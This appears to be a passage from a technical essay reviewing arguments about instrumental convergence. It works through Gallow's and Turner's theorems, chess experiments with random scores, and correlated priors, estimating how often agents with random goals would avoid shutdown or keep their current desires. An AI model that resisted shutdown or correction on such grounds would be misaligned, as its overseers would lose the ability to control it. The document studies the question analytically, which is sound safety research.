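Proposition 4 concerns choices among more than two acts and assumes that all values come from the same normal distribution. The more an act leaves to chance, the less likely it is to be the best. Gallow measures how concentrated an act's probabilities are by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results. This measure is 1 for a certain result and 1/√*k* for an even gamble over *k* worlds, and the spread of the act's expected utility across goals is proportional to it. Averaging over many worlds brings an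 act's expected utility close to the mean under almost every goal, so the act is rarely the best or the worst.

Suppose an agent with random values can choose between two acts with certain results and a gamble that gives each of a hundred other worlds an equal chance. It chooses the gamble about 25% of the time and each certain act about 37% of the time. If the values are exponentially distributed, it chooses the gamble about 40% of the time and each certain act about 30%, because the mean of an exponential distribution is above its median and so the gamble often beats both alternatives. With exponential values and ten certain acts instead of two, the gamble is best only about 1% of the time, since one of the ten will usually be well above average. A preference for certainty is therefore much less general than a preference for larger sets of outcomes.

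Proposition 5 shows that when *n* acts are available, a random agent chooses any particular one with probability at least 1/2^(*n* − 1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The bound can't be improved under the three conditions alone. If one of three worlds has a far wider spread of values than the other two, it is best half the time and worst half the time, so each of the others is best a quarter of the time. The counting formula would give each of the three worlds a probability of one third.

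For decisions with several stages, Gallow considers two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, while a sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks its first step accordingly. In "Take or Wait?", the agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With 100 prizes whose values are independent and identically distributed, either kind of agent takes the first prize only if it is the best of the 100, so it waits on the first day with probability 99%.

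A similar calculation suggests that an agent is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Two of the three possible worlds require keeping its desires, so with identically distributed values it keeps them for two thirds of goals, even though it may care about the change itself.

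Gallow therefore finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and illustrates this with Russian roulette. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play one round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option and all the others start with pulling the trigger, so a resolute agent that is equally likely to adopt any plan will probably play.

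One can check this without assuming that all plans are equally likely. Suppose the value of each way the game can end is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. If the game allows only one round, Proposition 3 implies even odds that a goal favours playing. If it allows two, about 64% of goals favour playing the first. Death is one more outcome with a random value in this model, so a one-sixth chance of it is a moderate drawback to weigh against an additional choice.

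The roulette case shows that an agent can seek options without protecting its life. This isn't reassuring about power-seeking, though, since the agent risks its life to have more options.

Gallow also argues that the biases don't clearly favour eliminating humanity, because humans might respond unpredictably to the attempt and a world without other agents might present fewer decisions. A bias can also raise the probability of an act while leaving it low. These are good reasons not to infer catastrophe from the propositions. But Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false" because in *some* decisions random desires don't favour survival, resources and the other supposedly convergent means. Bostrom claimed only that such means are useful in a wide range of situations, and a few exceptions don't refute that. Settling the matter would require knowing which decisions are typical,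 and Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to decisions.

### Complete plans and shared first steps

Proposition 3 also applies to complete plans, but its meaning there is disputed. One reader of Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, proposed an environment with a million time steps and a state described by 1,000 numbers. The agent can make small edits to the state, or first acquire technology, intelligence or resources that increase its later influence. The reader expected most random goals to favour acquiring these things early.

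Gallow answered that a resolute agent is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse. He added that two biases compete. A step that opens up more choices begins more plans, which makes the agent more likely to take it, but those plans may also be less predictable, which makes the agent less likely to take it. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the reader's environment.

The reader correctly replied that two complete plans can have equal odds even if nearly all of the best plans share a first step. In "Take or Wait?", for example, an agent is as likely to prefer the first prize to the fiftieth as the reverse, yet 99 of the 100 plans begin by waiting. Instrumental convergence is a claim about the first step, so comparing two whole plans doesn't address it, although Gallow's own result about choices that allow more choices does.

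To remove both of Gallow's biases, the reader then suggested a fully predictable environment with the same number of available actions after each first step. Improving technology would only make later edits larger, changing a number by 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the reader thought the advantage of this would be clear.

With independent values, larger edits lose their advantage. Each first step begins the same number of plans, and if every plan produces a different history with its own random value, each first step is equally likely to begin the best plan. A small edit gives a new independent value just as a large one does. Larger edits help only if nearby states have similar values, because an agent must then move further to find something much better. The reader's original proposal used such a prior, a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at nearby points can be correlated.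 The reader was right about first steps, but the example needs a different prior from Gallow's.

### Random evaluations in chess

Chess programs provide an experimental test of whether random values lead to a preference for options. A typical program uses a procedure called minimax: it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the final positions, and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their own best move. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. With a lookahead of one move the program played at random, as expected, but its strength rose rapidly as the lookahead increased.

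A deeper search can also win by finding checkmates, which has nothing to do with the random scores. Levene and Fenner explain in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* that the experiment controlled for this by letting the player with the shallower search recognise wins, losses and draws as far ahead as its opponent. The deeper search's remaining advantage had to come from the way minimax handled the random scores.

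The counting formula also explains why random scores make the program restrict its opponent's options and increase its own. Suppose White looks two moves ahead, one by each side, and must choose between a move that leaves Black two replies and a move that leaves ten. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest of the twelve scores is among the ten with probability 10/12, so White chooses the more restrictive move 83% of the time. With a third move of lookahead, White picks the highest score after each reply, so positions that leave White more choices tend to get higher scores.

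Levene and Fenner proved a general version. One move dominates another if, at every later stage within the lookahead, it gives Black at most as many choices as the other move does and White at least as many. A dominating move is at least as likely to be chosen as the move it dominates, and strictly more likely if the number of choices differs at any stage. The theorem assumes that after a given first move, all positions at the same depth allow the same number of moves. In one of their examples, move *a* leaves Black two replies, each followed by three choices for White, while move *b* leaves Black three replies, each followed by two choices for White. If scores never tie, White chooses *a* about 75% of the time.

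When neither move dominates the other, the number of possible scores can determine which one a random player prefers, even if all the scores are independent and uniform. Levene and Fenner change the example so that *b* leaves Black only one reply, still followed by two choices for White. If scores can only be 1 or 2, *a* is among the best moves for 82% of score assignments and *b* for 81%. With three possible scores the order reverses, to 70% and 73%, and it stays reversed for any larger number of scores. In the limit without ties, White chooses *b* 55% of the time.

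The depth of the search can matter too. In *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, Levene and Fenner (2023) studied moves that each lead to a uniform tree, in which both players always have the same number of choices. They found that the preferred move can alternate as the depth changes between odd and even. Suppose one move leads to a tree with two choices at every turn and another to a tree with three. Looking two moves ahead, White prefers the narrower tree with probability 60%, because the extra choices belong to Black. Looking three moves ahead, White gets the last choice and prefers the wider tree with probability 56%. An action that leads to more options overall therefore doesn't necessarily give the agent more options.

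In *Randomised Evaluations in Single Agent Search*, Althoefer and Heuser (2005) used a single-player sliding-tile puzzle with about 11.6 million positions and added random noise to six ordinary scoring rules. If a rule gives equally good scores to three positions in one branch and one position in another, a little noise makes the program take the first branch 75% of the time. Adding uniform noise improved the success rate of four of the six rules when the program looked four moves ahead, and of all six when it looked five or six ahead. The program still had a fixed goal, so the experiment is less direct evidence about random goals than the chess result, but it shows the same preference for branches with many good outcomes.

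The chess program is close to an agent with a random goal, except that it draws new scores before every move. It can't pursue any one plan for long, yet it accumulates mobility, and this helps it win. Whether mobility helps a player win depends on the game. Levene and Fenner have to assume that restricting the opponent and keeping one's own choices open leads to better positions, an assumption they consider reasonable for chess and Othello.

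In *An Answer*, his reply to a question about the experiment, Beal (1994) expected the effect in "essentially all games that humans like to play", but he qualified this for Go. The number of available moves in Go falls steadily as the board fills and is nearly the same for both players, so random scores might give no advantage. He suggested adding the number of captured stones to the score, which he thought would restore the benefit, though he had not tried it.

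## Does it matter what a goal is defined over?

A random goal assigns random values to outcomes, so someone has to decide what counts as an outcome before drawing a goal. Gallow used whole worlds, and the chess program used board positions. In an example Turner later worked through, the same agent facing the same choice avoids shutdown under almost every random goal, under 16 in 17, or under only half, depending on what the goals assign values to.

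### The pixel-flipping environment

The environment is deterministic. The agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 time steps. At each step it picks one pixel, which changes colour in the next image. If it picks the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later choices have no effect on what it sees. If it picks the second pixel instead, it keeps control until the end.

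Suppose a goal gives a value to each observation history, meaning the complete sequence of images. An agent that dies can get only one sequence, while an agent that survives chooses among 10,000 pixels 49 more times and so can get any of 10,000^49 = 10^196 sequences. By the orbit theorem, at least 10^196 out of every 10^196 + 1 shuffled versions of a goal favour picking the second pixel, which keeps the agent alive, if ties count in its favour.

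Milder losses of control give similar numbers. Suppose the first action leaves the agent alive but able to flip only two of the pixels. It can then choose from 2^49 (about 5.6 × 10^14) sequences. The unrestricted agent's 10^196 sequences contain about 1.8 × 10^181 separate copies of a set that size, so goals that favour keeping full control outnumber the others by at least that factor.

These numbers are so large because histories multiply with every step. Even with an image of 2 by 2 pixels, a surviving agent has 4^49 histories, or about 3 × 10^29. But if the goal depends only on the final image, all histories that end in the same image are equivalent. Turner counts 16 final images for an agent that survives and one for an agent that dies, so at least 16/17 (about 94%) of the goals in an orbit favour survival.

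Strictly, the last figure should be 8/9. Each flip changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, so an agent that must flip exactly one pixel per step can reach only half of the 16 images at any given time. It can reach all 16 if it may sometimes leave the image alone. Either way, more time adds histories but not final images. On the larger screen, 49 flips can produce about 10^133 different final images, so survival would be the better choice for the overwhelming majority of goals, even if they depended only on the final image.

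### Goals that include the agent's actions

The tendency disappears if a goal can also depend on what the agent does. Suppose the agent chooses between two buttons, L and R, twice. Pressing L first kills it, so the second choice has no effect. If goals are defined over what the agent observes, L leads to one outcome and R leads to two, so an exchangeable prior without ties favours R as the first press with probability 2/3.

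If goals are defined over actions as well as observations, there are four outcomes: LL, LR, RL and RR. For any goal that makes L strictly the better first press, swapping the value of LL with that of RL, and the value of LR with that of RR, produces a goal whose best outcome starts with R. As in the Pac-Man proof, the swap gives each goal its own partner, but here it also turns every goal that favours R into one that favours L. Each orbit therefore contains as many goals that strictly favour L as goals that strictly favour R.

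The proof for the pixel environment is the same. There are 10^196 sequences of later choices after each first action, whether or not those choices affect the image. The proof pairs each history that begins with death with the one that begins with the second pixel and continues with the same choices, then swaps the values within each pair. Because the environment is deterministic, the actions determine the images, so nothing else needs matching. Under an exchangeable prior without ties, each of the 10^200 complete action sequences is equally likely to be the best. Turner compares the resulting behaviour to "random twitching" and expects no interesting tendency in environments with chance events either, but didn't work that case out.

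Goals that ignore actions are a special case of goals over full histories, but including them doesn't bring the tendency back if the values are independent draws from a continuous distribution. A goal that ignores actions must give exactly the same value to any two histories that differ only in the agent's actions, and the probability of drawing such a goal is zero.

The proof also assumes that the agent keeps making choices after it dies. If death ended the list of choices, there would again be one history after L and two after R. Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices, but "Take or Wait?" still shows a strong tendency to wait because the game ends when the agent takes a prize, and no meaningless choices follow to equalize the number of histories. The equal count is a better model of confinement than of shutdown, since a robot in a locked room can still wave its arms, while a robot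 without power can't.

For the 2 by 2 version, the results are as follows, using Turner's count of final images and assuming no ties:

| What the goal gives values to | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Share of an orbit favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and images | 4^49 | 4^49 | 1/2 |
| Sequence of images | 1 | 4^49 | all but about 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
| Final image | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
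| Whether the agent is alive | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Including more detail can therefore strengthen the tendency or remove it. The detail matters only if one action leads to more of it than the other.

### Goals built from features

All these counts treat every shuffled version of a goal as a goal the agent might have. Turner called this assumption "unrealistic", since people usually reward AI systems for observable features, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football program scores. Nobody could choose a separate reward for each state in a world with a trillion states. Shuffling rewards among individual game states would nearly always produce a goal that no simple rule could describe.

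Turner instead gives each feature a weight and shuffles the weights. In one small gridworld, the agent starts in the middle and can settle on any of two squares on the left or three on the right. If every square has its own value, the orbit theorem guarantees only that at least half of the shuffled goals favour going right, because the three squares on the right contain just one complete copy of the two on the left. Under an exchangeable prior without ties, the exact figure is 3/5.

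Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape marked on a square. The left side has a triangle and a blank square, and the right side has a circle, a star and a blank square. Blank squares are worth zero, so they give neither side an advantage. That leaves one shape against two, and the guarantee rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if we count an indifferent agent as favouring the right. An agent is indifferent, for example, when all three weights are negative, because it wants a blank square and can find one on either side. If each weight is independently as likely to be negative as positive, this happens for one goal in eight, and the remaining goals favour the right by two to one.

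The method works here because swapping the triangle square with the circle square has the same effect on rewards as swapping the weights of triangles and circles. Turner proved that whenever the features match the layout in this way, a symmetry between sets of squares carries over to the feature weights.

They don't always match. In another gridworld, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, *ax* + *by*. Going left lets the agent settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right lets it settle at (1, 0) or (1, 1). Exchanging *a* and *b* doesn't turn one side into the other, even though they look like mirror images. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left. Exchanging these weights changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member, and the guarantee no longer holds.

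The agent's choice then depends on the signs of the weights. The best available reward is *a* + max(0, *b*) on the right and −*a* + max(0, −*b*) on the left, so the agent goes right exactly when 2*a* + *b* is positive. Suppose each weight is positive with probability *p*, independently of the other weight and of both weights' sizes, and that the two sizes come from the same continuous distribution. The agent then goes right with probability *p*. An observer who thinks designers mostly reward things they want more of would set *p* high, but nothing about the gridworld supports choosing a high value.

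The signs of the reward weights also matter in Turner's discussion of the strategy game StarCraft II. Suppose designers train a program with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game. If at least one weight is positive, Turner expects the program to learn to survive and gather that resource. If all the weights are negative, it should learn to throw its resources away, after which it would have no incentive to avoid losing. If all are zero, it learns nothing. Turner reasoned about these cases without training any programs. If there are ten resources and each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, 1,023 out of 1,024 combinations of signs include a positive weight, so by Turner's reasoning the program would learn to survive under nearly all of them.

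Negative weights don't always make an agent passive, though. A commenter pointed out that a player who starts with a large stock might build infrastructure to spend it faster, or cripple an opponent who could interfere. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but not in the standard one against a fixed opponent, where the starting stock is small and easy to get rid of. An agent that wants less of something may also need control if other things keep supplying it.

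### Which shuffled goals have to be plausible?

The general condition allows some shuffled versions of a goal to be implausible. Suppose the set of options B contains *n* copies of the set A, and a different swap of outcomes turns A into each copy. Consider the plausible goals that make the agent more likely to choose from A. If each of the *n* swaps turns every one of these goals into another plausible goal, the proof still works, and plausible goals that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to one within each orbit.

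In the earlier Pac-Man example, two of the six goals make death the best outcome. If an observer rules out both, the condition holds automatically, because no plausible goal favours death. If the observer allows both, swapping death with each fruit produces the four goals that favour survival, and the condition holds only if all four are plausible too. Adding a plausible goal can break the condition only if that goal favours death.

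Turner thinks people can specify a wide enough range of objectives for the condition to hold in the situations that matter. The coordinate example shows why this needs checking case by case. A designer who can choose any two weights has infinitely many possible goals, but still can't set the value of each square separately.

The result is still only a count of goals. For example, a prior that favours goals with short descriptions could give the swapped goals much less weight.

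### Is any kind of outcome the right one?

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave reasons to doubt that watching how agents behave can settle the matter. Suppose someone pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. This wastes $150 if the traveller's goal concerns only which city to be in, but if it concerns the whole journey, the traveller may like round trips. Ngo credits the researcher Rohin Shah with the general point that, for any series of choices, some utility function over complete histories makes exactly those choices best.

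Goals over momentary states rule out more behaviour, but they also exclude some reasonable goals. Ngo's post gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years. There may be no snapshot of the world that shows whether this happened, since the records could be lost or forged. Defining goals over states doesn't fully solve the original problem either. The traveller comes back to San Francisco slightly older and with new memories, so never returns to exactly the same state. One has to decide which differences to ignore, and Ngo notes that no theorem about consistent preferences determines which ones. In an edit at the top of the post, Ngo withdraws confidence in its two formal definitions but keeps the broad argument.

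Every behaviour fits *some* goal over histories, but that doesn't show how common such goals are. In a separate online discussion with Turner about the claim that "most" goals lead to power-seeking, Ngo argued that an agent that acts at random part of the time can be very simple, but a utility function that makes all its actions optimal would have to be extremely complicated. Turner agreed that random goals over complete histories might show no instrumental convergence, but replied that reward functions are much more restricted. They usually add up rewards over time and depend on what the agent observes, so an agent can often earn reward repeatedly by the same means, but only while it keeps operating.

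This is a good defence of the claim about reward functions, but it gives up the claim about arbitrary goals. It also works only if agents' goals resemble their reward functions, which Ngo disputed in the same discussion.

Another exchange shows that the choice of outcomes is part of the prior. If any environment is given a log that records every action but affects nothing else, each state then contains the agent's whole history of actions. As long as the same number of actions is always available, an exchangeable prior over these new states gives no reason to expect shutdown avoidance. A critic of Turner's theorems found it absurd that a log nobody reads could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner replied that the agent behaves as before if the observer keeps the *old* prior, under which values don't depend on the log. That prior is no longer exchangeable over the new states, because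 it always gives equal values to states that differ only in the log.

Turner's answer seems right, and it means that ignorance alone gives no reason to choose one prior over the other. Each is unbiased about one list of outcomes and heavily biased about the other, so choosing between them requires a view about what agents are likely to care about.

A reader of Ngo's argument proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if the difference between them wouldn't matter to any process that produces agents. This would rule out most goals that require one exact sequence of random twitches, since hardly anyone would build or select an agent for that. It would also rule out most of the 10^196 observation histories as separate outcomes, since few designers care whether one pixel in a webcam image changed colour at step 31 or step 32. The proposal makes the list of outcomes depend on facts about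 designers and training, and neither the 50% figure for action histories nor the near-certainty for observation histories would still follow.

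## What changes when similar outcomes have similar values?

Gallow's conditions require the values of different outcomes to be independent. If two histories count as one outcome whenever nobody would care about the difference, they therefore have either exactly the same value or independent values. A prior without this requirement can allow degrees of similarity, so that one outcome's value gives some information about the values of similar outcomes. Some commenters on Gallow's draft, which appeared online in June 2023, objected to the independence requirement, and one of them suggested a Gaussian process as a somewhat more realistic prior.

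### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. An observer specifies one by choosing a mean value for each point and a covariance function, or kernel. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) describes the kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) as defining the covariance between any pair of inputs *x* and *x*′. Evaluating the kernel on every pair from a list of *N* inputs gives an *N* × *N* covariance matrix.

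A common kernel is e^(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where *d* is the distance between two outcomes and ℓ is a length scale. Outcomes much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same value, and outcomes several times ℓ apart have nearly unrelated values. As ℓ shrinks towards zero, the values become independent normal draws.

If the mean is the same everywhere, this prior doesn't favour any outcome over another. It meets Gallow's first two conditions but not the third. Proposition 3, which gives even odds between any two acts, still holds despite the commenter's objection, because the difference between the acts' expected utilities is normal with mean zero whatever the correlations.

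Proposition 5 no longer holds when similar outcomes have similar values. It gives each of three acts at least a 25% probability of being best. But suppose the acts lead with certainty to three worlds arranged in a line, where the values of neighbouring worlds have a correlation of 0.9 and, under the kernel above, those of the two end worlds have a correlation of 0.66. The middle world is then best for only 12% of goals, and each end world is best for 44%. A smooth function tends to keep rising or falling, so its highest value on a short stretch is usually at one of the ends.

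With smooth goals, how far apart the reachable outcomes are can matter more than how many there are. Suppose outcomes lie along a line, and one action makes a million outcomes available, all between 0 and 1, while another makes only two available, at −1 and 2. If values are independent, one of those two is best for only one goal in 500,001. If values rise or fall in a straight line, one of those two is best for every goal that doesn't value all outcomes equally.

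### The million-step model

Jeremy Gillen was the reader who proposed the environment with a million time steps and 1,000 state variables, as *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies* confirms. Each goal in the model is drawn from a Gaussian process over complete histories, so it takes a billion numbers as input and returns one value. Gillen didn't calculate how many such goals would favour acquiring technology, intelligence or resources early, and acknowledged that including intelligence would also require modelling an agent that can't already predict everything.

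The simplified version, in which technology turns edits of ±0.01 into edits of ±0.1, is easier to check, at least for extreme values of ℓ. The first step can raise or lower any of the 1,000 numbers or improve technology, which makes 2,001 options. If ℓ is far below 0.01, values are practically independent, so larger edits have no advantage and improving technology is the best first step for only one goal in 2,001.

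At the other extreme, ℓ is so large that the goal is practically a weighted sum of the billion numbers. Suppose each edit lasts until the agent reverses it. Waiting a step before improving technology is then better only if one small edit at the first step is worth more than ten at the second. This almost never happens, since an edit made one step later still affects all but one of the same states. Improving technology first is therefore better under nearly every goal.

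The advantage of larger edits can depend almost completely on the distribution over desires, although Gillen wrote that it depends on it only "a little". But the prior that defeats the argument is an odd one, under which changing one number by 0.01 at one moment gives the history an unrelated value. Under priors between the extremes, larger edits spread the possible histories further apart, which gives the agent a more varied selection. This should favour technology for most goals, but finding how large that majority is would take a simulation.

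### Derrida's tree of outcomes

In 1985, Derrida introduced the generalized random energy model, a correlated version of the random energy model. Its configurations are the tips of a tree. Each branch gets an independent normal value, and a configuration's value is the sum of the values along the path from the trunk to its tip. Two configurations share all the terms up to the point where their paths separate, so those that separate late have similar values. The configurations' values form a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on where two paths separate.

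One example is a two-level tree with *N* two-valued variables. The first half of the variables determine the branch and the second half determine the outcome within it, so there are 2^(*N*/2) branches with 2^(*N*/2) outcomes each. The total variance is *N*, as in the independent model, and the branch accounts for a share *r* of it.

For any *r* up to 0.5, the best outcome is worth about 1.18*N*, the same as with independent values. Reaching that total requires a branch worth 1.18*rN*, and there are enough branches for at least one to be worth that much. At *r* = 0.8, the same total would require a branch worth 0.94*N*, but the best branch is worth only about 0.74*N*. The best outcome within that branch adds 0.37*N*, for a total of about 1.12*N*. Even strong correlation therefore lowers the best value by only about 5% when there are this many branches.

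The correlation has a larger effect on the imperfect agent. If values are independent, the agent's choice freezes onto a few outcomes once β passes 1.18. At *r* = 0.8, it freezes in two stages. Above β = 0.93, the agent nearly always picks one of a few top branches, but it spreads its choices over an enormous number of outcomes within them until β passes 1.86. Between these two thresholds, the agent can reliably bring about a broad kind of outcome while the details remain unpredictable.

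### Shutdown against a thousand outcomes

The smallest useful tree has only two branches. One contains a single outcome, shutdown, and the other contains *M* outcomes that the agent can reach by staying active. Each outcome's value has variance 1, of which the branch contributes a share *r*:

value of shutdown = √*r* × *S* + √(1 − *r*) × *Z*₀

value of active outcome *i* = √*r* × *A* + √(1 − *r*) × *Z*ᵢ

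Here *S*, *A* and all the *Z*s are independent standard normal variables. The agent prefers shutdown if

√*r* × (*S* − *A*) + √(1 − *r*) × *Z*₀ > √(1 − *r*) × (largest *Z*ᵢ).

The left side is normal with variance 2*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + *r*. The agent therefore prefers shutdown exactly when a standard normal variable exceeds √((1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)) times the largest *Z*ᵢ. With *M* = 1,000, the largest *Z*ᵢ averages 3.24. Averaging over its distribution gives these probabilities:

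| Share *r* common to each branch | Staying active is best, *M* = 1,000 | Independent outcomes that would give the same odds | Staying active is best, *M* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 29 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 3.4 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 0.63 |

At *r* = 0.9, a thousand active outcomes are worth little more than three independent ones. The value a goal assigns to an outcome depends mostly on whether the agent is active at all, and under this prior a goal is as likely to disfavor activity as to favor it.

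For large *M*, the largest *Z*ᵢ is close to √(2 ln *M*), and a standard normal variable exceeds a large number *x* with probability roughly e^(−*x*²/2). Substituting the threshold for *x* shows that the probability of preferring shutdown shrinks roughly as

*M*^(−(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)).

The exponent is −1 when *r* = 0, −1/3 when *r* = 0.5 and −1/19 when *r* = 0.9. The formula leaves out slowly changing factors, so it predicts the rate of decline better than the probability itself. At *r* = 0.5, it predicts that increasing the number of active outcomes from a thousand to a million cuts the probability of preferring shutdown tenfold. The probability actually falls about twelvefold, from 3.3% to 0.27%. At *r* = 0.9, about 3 × 10²³ active outcomes would be needed for staying active to be best for 99% of goals, compared with 99 if the outcomes were independent.

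For any fixed *r* below 1, a preference for shutdown becomes unlikely once there are enough outcomes. But extra outcomes usually come from describing the same ones in finer detail, so they closely resemble existing outcomes. Suppose *r* = 0.5 and each of the thousand active outcomes splits into a thousand variants, with only 0.01% of the variance distinguishing the variants. There are now a million outcomes, but the probability of preferring shutdown falls only from 3.3% to 3.1%. Similarly, under a correlated prior, counting the grains of sand in the opening example separately has little effect on this probability if the prior already makes sand nearly irrelevant.

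These percentages also depend on the tail of the distribution of the individual terms. If the terms are exponential instead of normal, with the same variance, staying active is best for 92% of goals at *r* = 0.9, up from 77%. A heavier tail makes it more likely that one of the thousand outcomes is good enough to outweigh a strong dislike of activity in general.

### Correlation that doesn't affect the choice

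High correlation by itself doesn't weaken the case for keeping options open. Suppose the value of every outcome, including shutdown, contains the same random term, which accounts for 99% of the variance. The values of any two outcomes then have a correlation of 0.99, but the shared term cancels when they are compared. The prior is still exchangeable, and staying active is still best for 1,000 out of 1,001 goals. The shared term also doesn't change how much risk an agent would accept, because that depends only on ratios of differences in value.

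Outcomes can also form clusters that each contain outcomes from both options. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to keep a car. Without the car it can reach one hotel in each of ten cities, and with it a different thousand in each. The city accounts for 99% of the variance in how much the agent values a hotel, and the rest varies independently between hotels. Whichever city contains the best hotel, each of that city's 1,001 hotels is equally likely to be the best, so the agent needs the car for 1,000 out of 1,001 goals, the same fraction the counting formula gives.

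The average gain from keeping the car is much smaller, though, at about 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 if all the hotels had independent values. A modest drawback to keeping the car could therefore make the agent give it up. Correlation reduces the *share* of goals that favour an action only when similar outcomes lie mostly on the same side of the choice. Shutdown is plausibly such a case, because a goal can easily depend on something all active futures share, such as electricity use or the chance of harming someone.

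### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad uses similar states to challenge the power-seeking theorems. He starts with an environment from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. It can't reverse any of these choices, but in either room it can move among several states. The right-hand room allows the most patterns of movement and shutdown the fewest, so the theorem ranks going right above going left and both above shutting down.

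Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it can move from any state to any other in one step. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the same theorem, most shuffled goals now favour Dreamland, whatever the discount rate. The states can be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep, so designers who can't persuade an agent to shut down could apparently persuade it to count sheep forever.

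Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger wouldn't last, because designers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Replacing a shutdown state with a large network of states would then have little effect on behaviour, so the fact that shutdown leads only to itself would show little about how likely an agent is to choose it. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this reply, but thinks defenders can't use it without giving up their argument.

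The first alternative is harder to accept than the example suggests. Dreamland has to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, which is easy when elsewhere means two small rooms but much harder when it means the rest of the world. The conclusion also requires giving equal weight to all the shuffled goals, including those that value one way of counting sheep far more than another.

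The second alternative is the better one, and a correlated prior shows how much of the counting argument it gives up. Let Dreamland have 1,000 states and let the rooms offer ten, and assume a patient agent that cares only about the state it settles in. All values are normal with the same mean and variance, and the ten room states are independent of one another and of Dreamland:

| Prior over the Dreamland states | Share of goals favouring Dreamland |
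|---|---|
| Independent values | 99% |
| 99% of the variance in common | 15% |
| 99.99% of the variance in common | 9.6% |
| A single shutdown state instead | 9.1% |

If the Dreamland states are similar enough, all thousand count as about one, and adding more makes little difference. But the ten room states still count as ten because the prior treats them as different. One can therefore consistently hold that Dreamland wouldn't tempt most agents and that most agents would avoid shutdown.

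Defenders can no longer infer the conclusion from a diagram of which states lead to which. If the ten room states also have 99% of their variance in common, the share favouring Dreamland rises to 55%, and the rooms would have a similarly slight advantage over a single shutdown state. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't settle which case applies. Settling that requires a reason to think that, under agents' goals, value differs more among active futures than between activity and shutdown.

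A kernel specifies how closely the values of different outcomes are related, but it doesn't justify that choice. The relevant distance between outcomes depends on what the agent cares about, and an observer can easily misjudge it. Two chess positions that differ only in the placement of one pawn look almost identical, yet one may be a win for White and the other a loss. An observer whose prior assumes that value varies smoothly with the arrangement of the pieces would expect the two positions to have nearly the same value, and would be wrong about an agent that wants White to win.

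## How do interactions inside a goal change the value of control?

The value of many things an agent might care about depends on what else is in place. A bridge, for example, is worth little without a road at each end. The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed with Simon Levin and Edward Weinberger in the late 1980s, has a parameter for how strongly the parts of a configuration interact. Biologists use it to model fitness, but it can also serve as a prior over goals. Used this way, it shows how much an agent would gain by controlling more of the world, and how much of that gain depends on being able to find the best outcome.

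### The NK model

A configuration *s* has *N* features, each set to 0 or 1. Every feature makes a contribution that depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* other features, and the value of the configuration is the sum:

*V*(*s*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ and the settings of feature *i*'s *K* partners)

Each *f*ᵢ is a table of 2^(*K* + 1) random numbers, one for each combination of settings of feature *i* and its *K* partners, drawn independently from the same distribution. The partners can be chosen at random, or the features can be placed in a circle so that each one's partners are the next *K*, as in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025).

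Here is an example with three features on a circle and *K* = 1. The first contribution depends on features 1 and 2, the second on features 2 and 3, and the third on features 3 and 1:

| Configuration | First contribution | Second contribution | Third contribution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 001 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
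| 101 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 110 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 111 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The best configuration is 111, but 000 is also a local optimum, because changing any one of its features lowers the value. An agent that starts at 000 and accepts only improvements will stay there, with a value of 5.

With *K* = 0, the best setting of each feature doesn't depend on the others, so there is only one local optimum. With *K* = *N* − 1, changing any feature replaces every contribution, so all configurations have independent values, as in the random energy model. For values of *K* between these, changing one feature replaces on average *K* + 1 of the *N* contributions. With *N* = 100 and *K* = 9, the values of configurations that differ in one feature therefore have a correlation of 0.9. If the contributions are normally distributed, the NK model is a Gaussian process.

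### What control is worth to an agent that finds the best outcome

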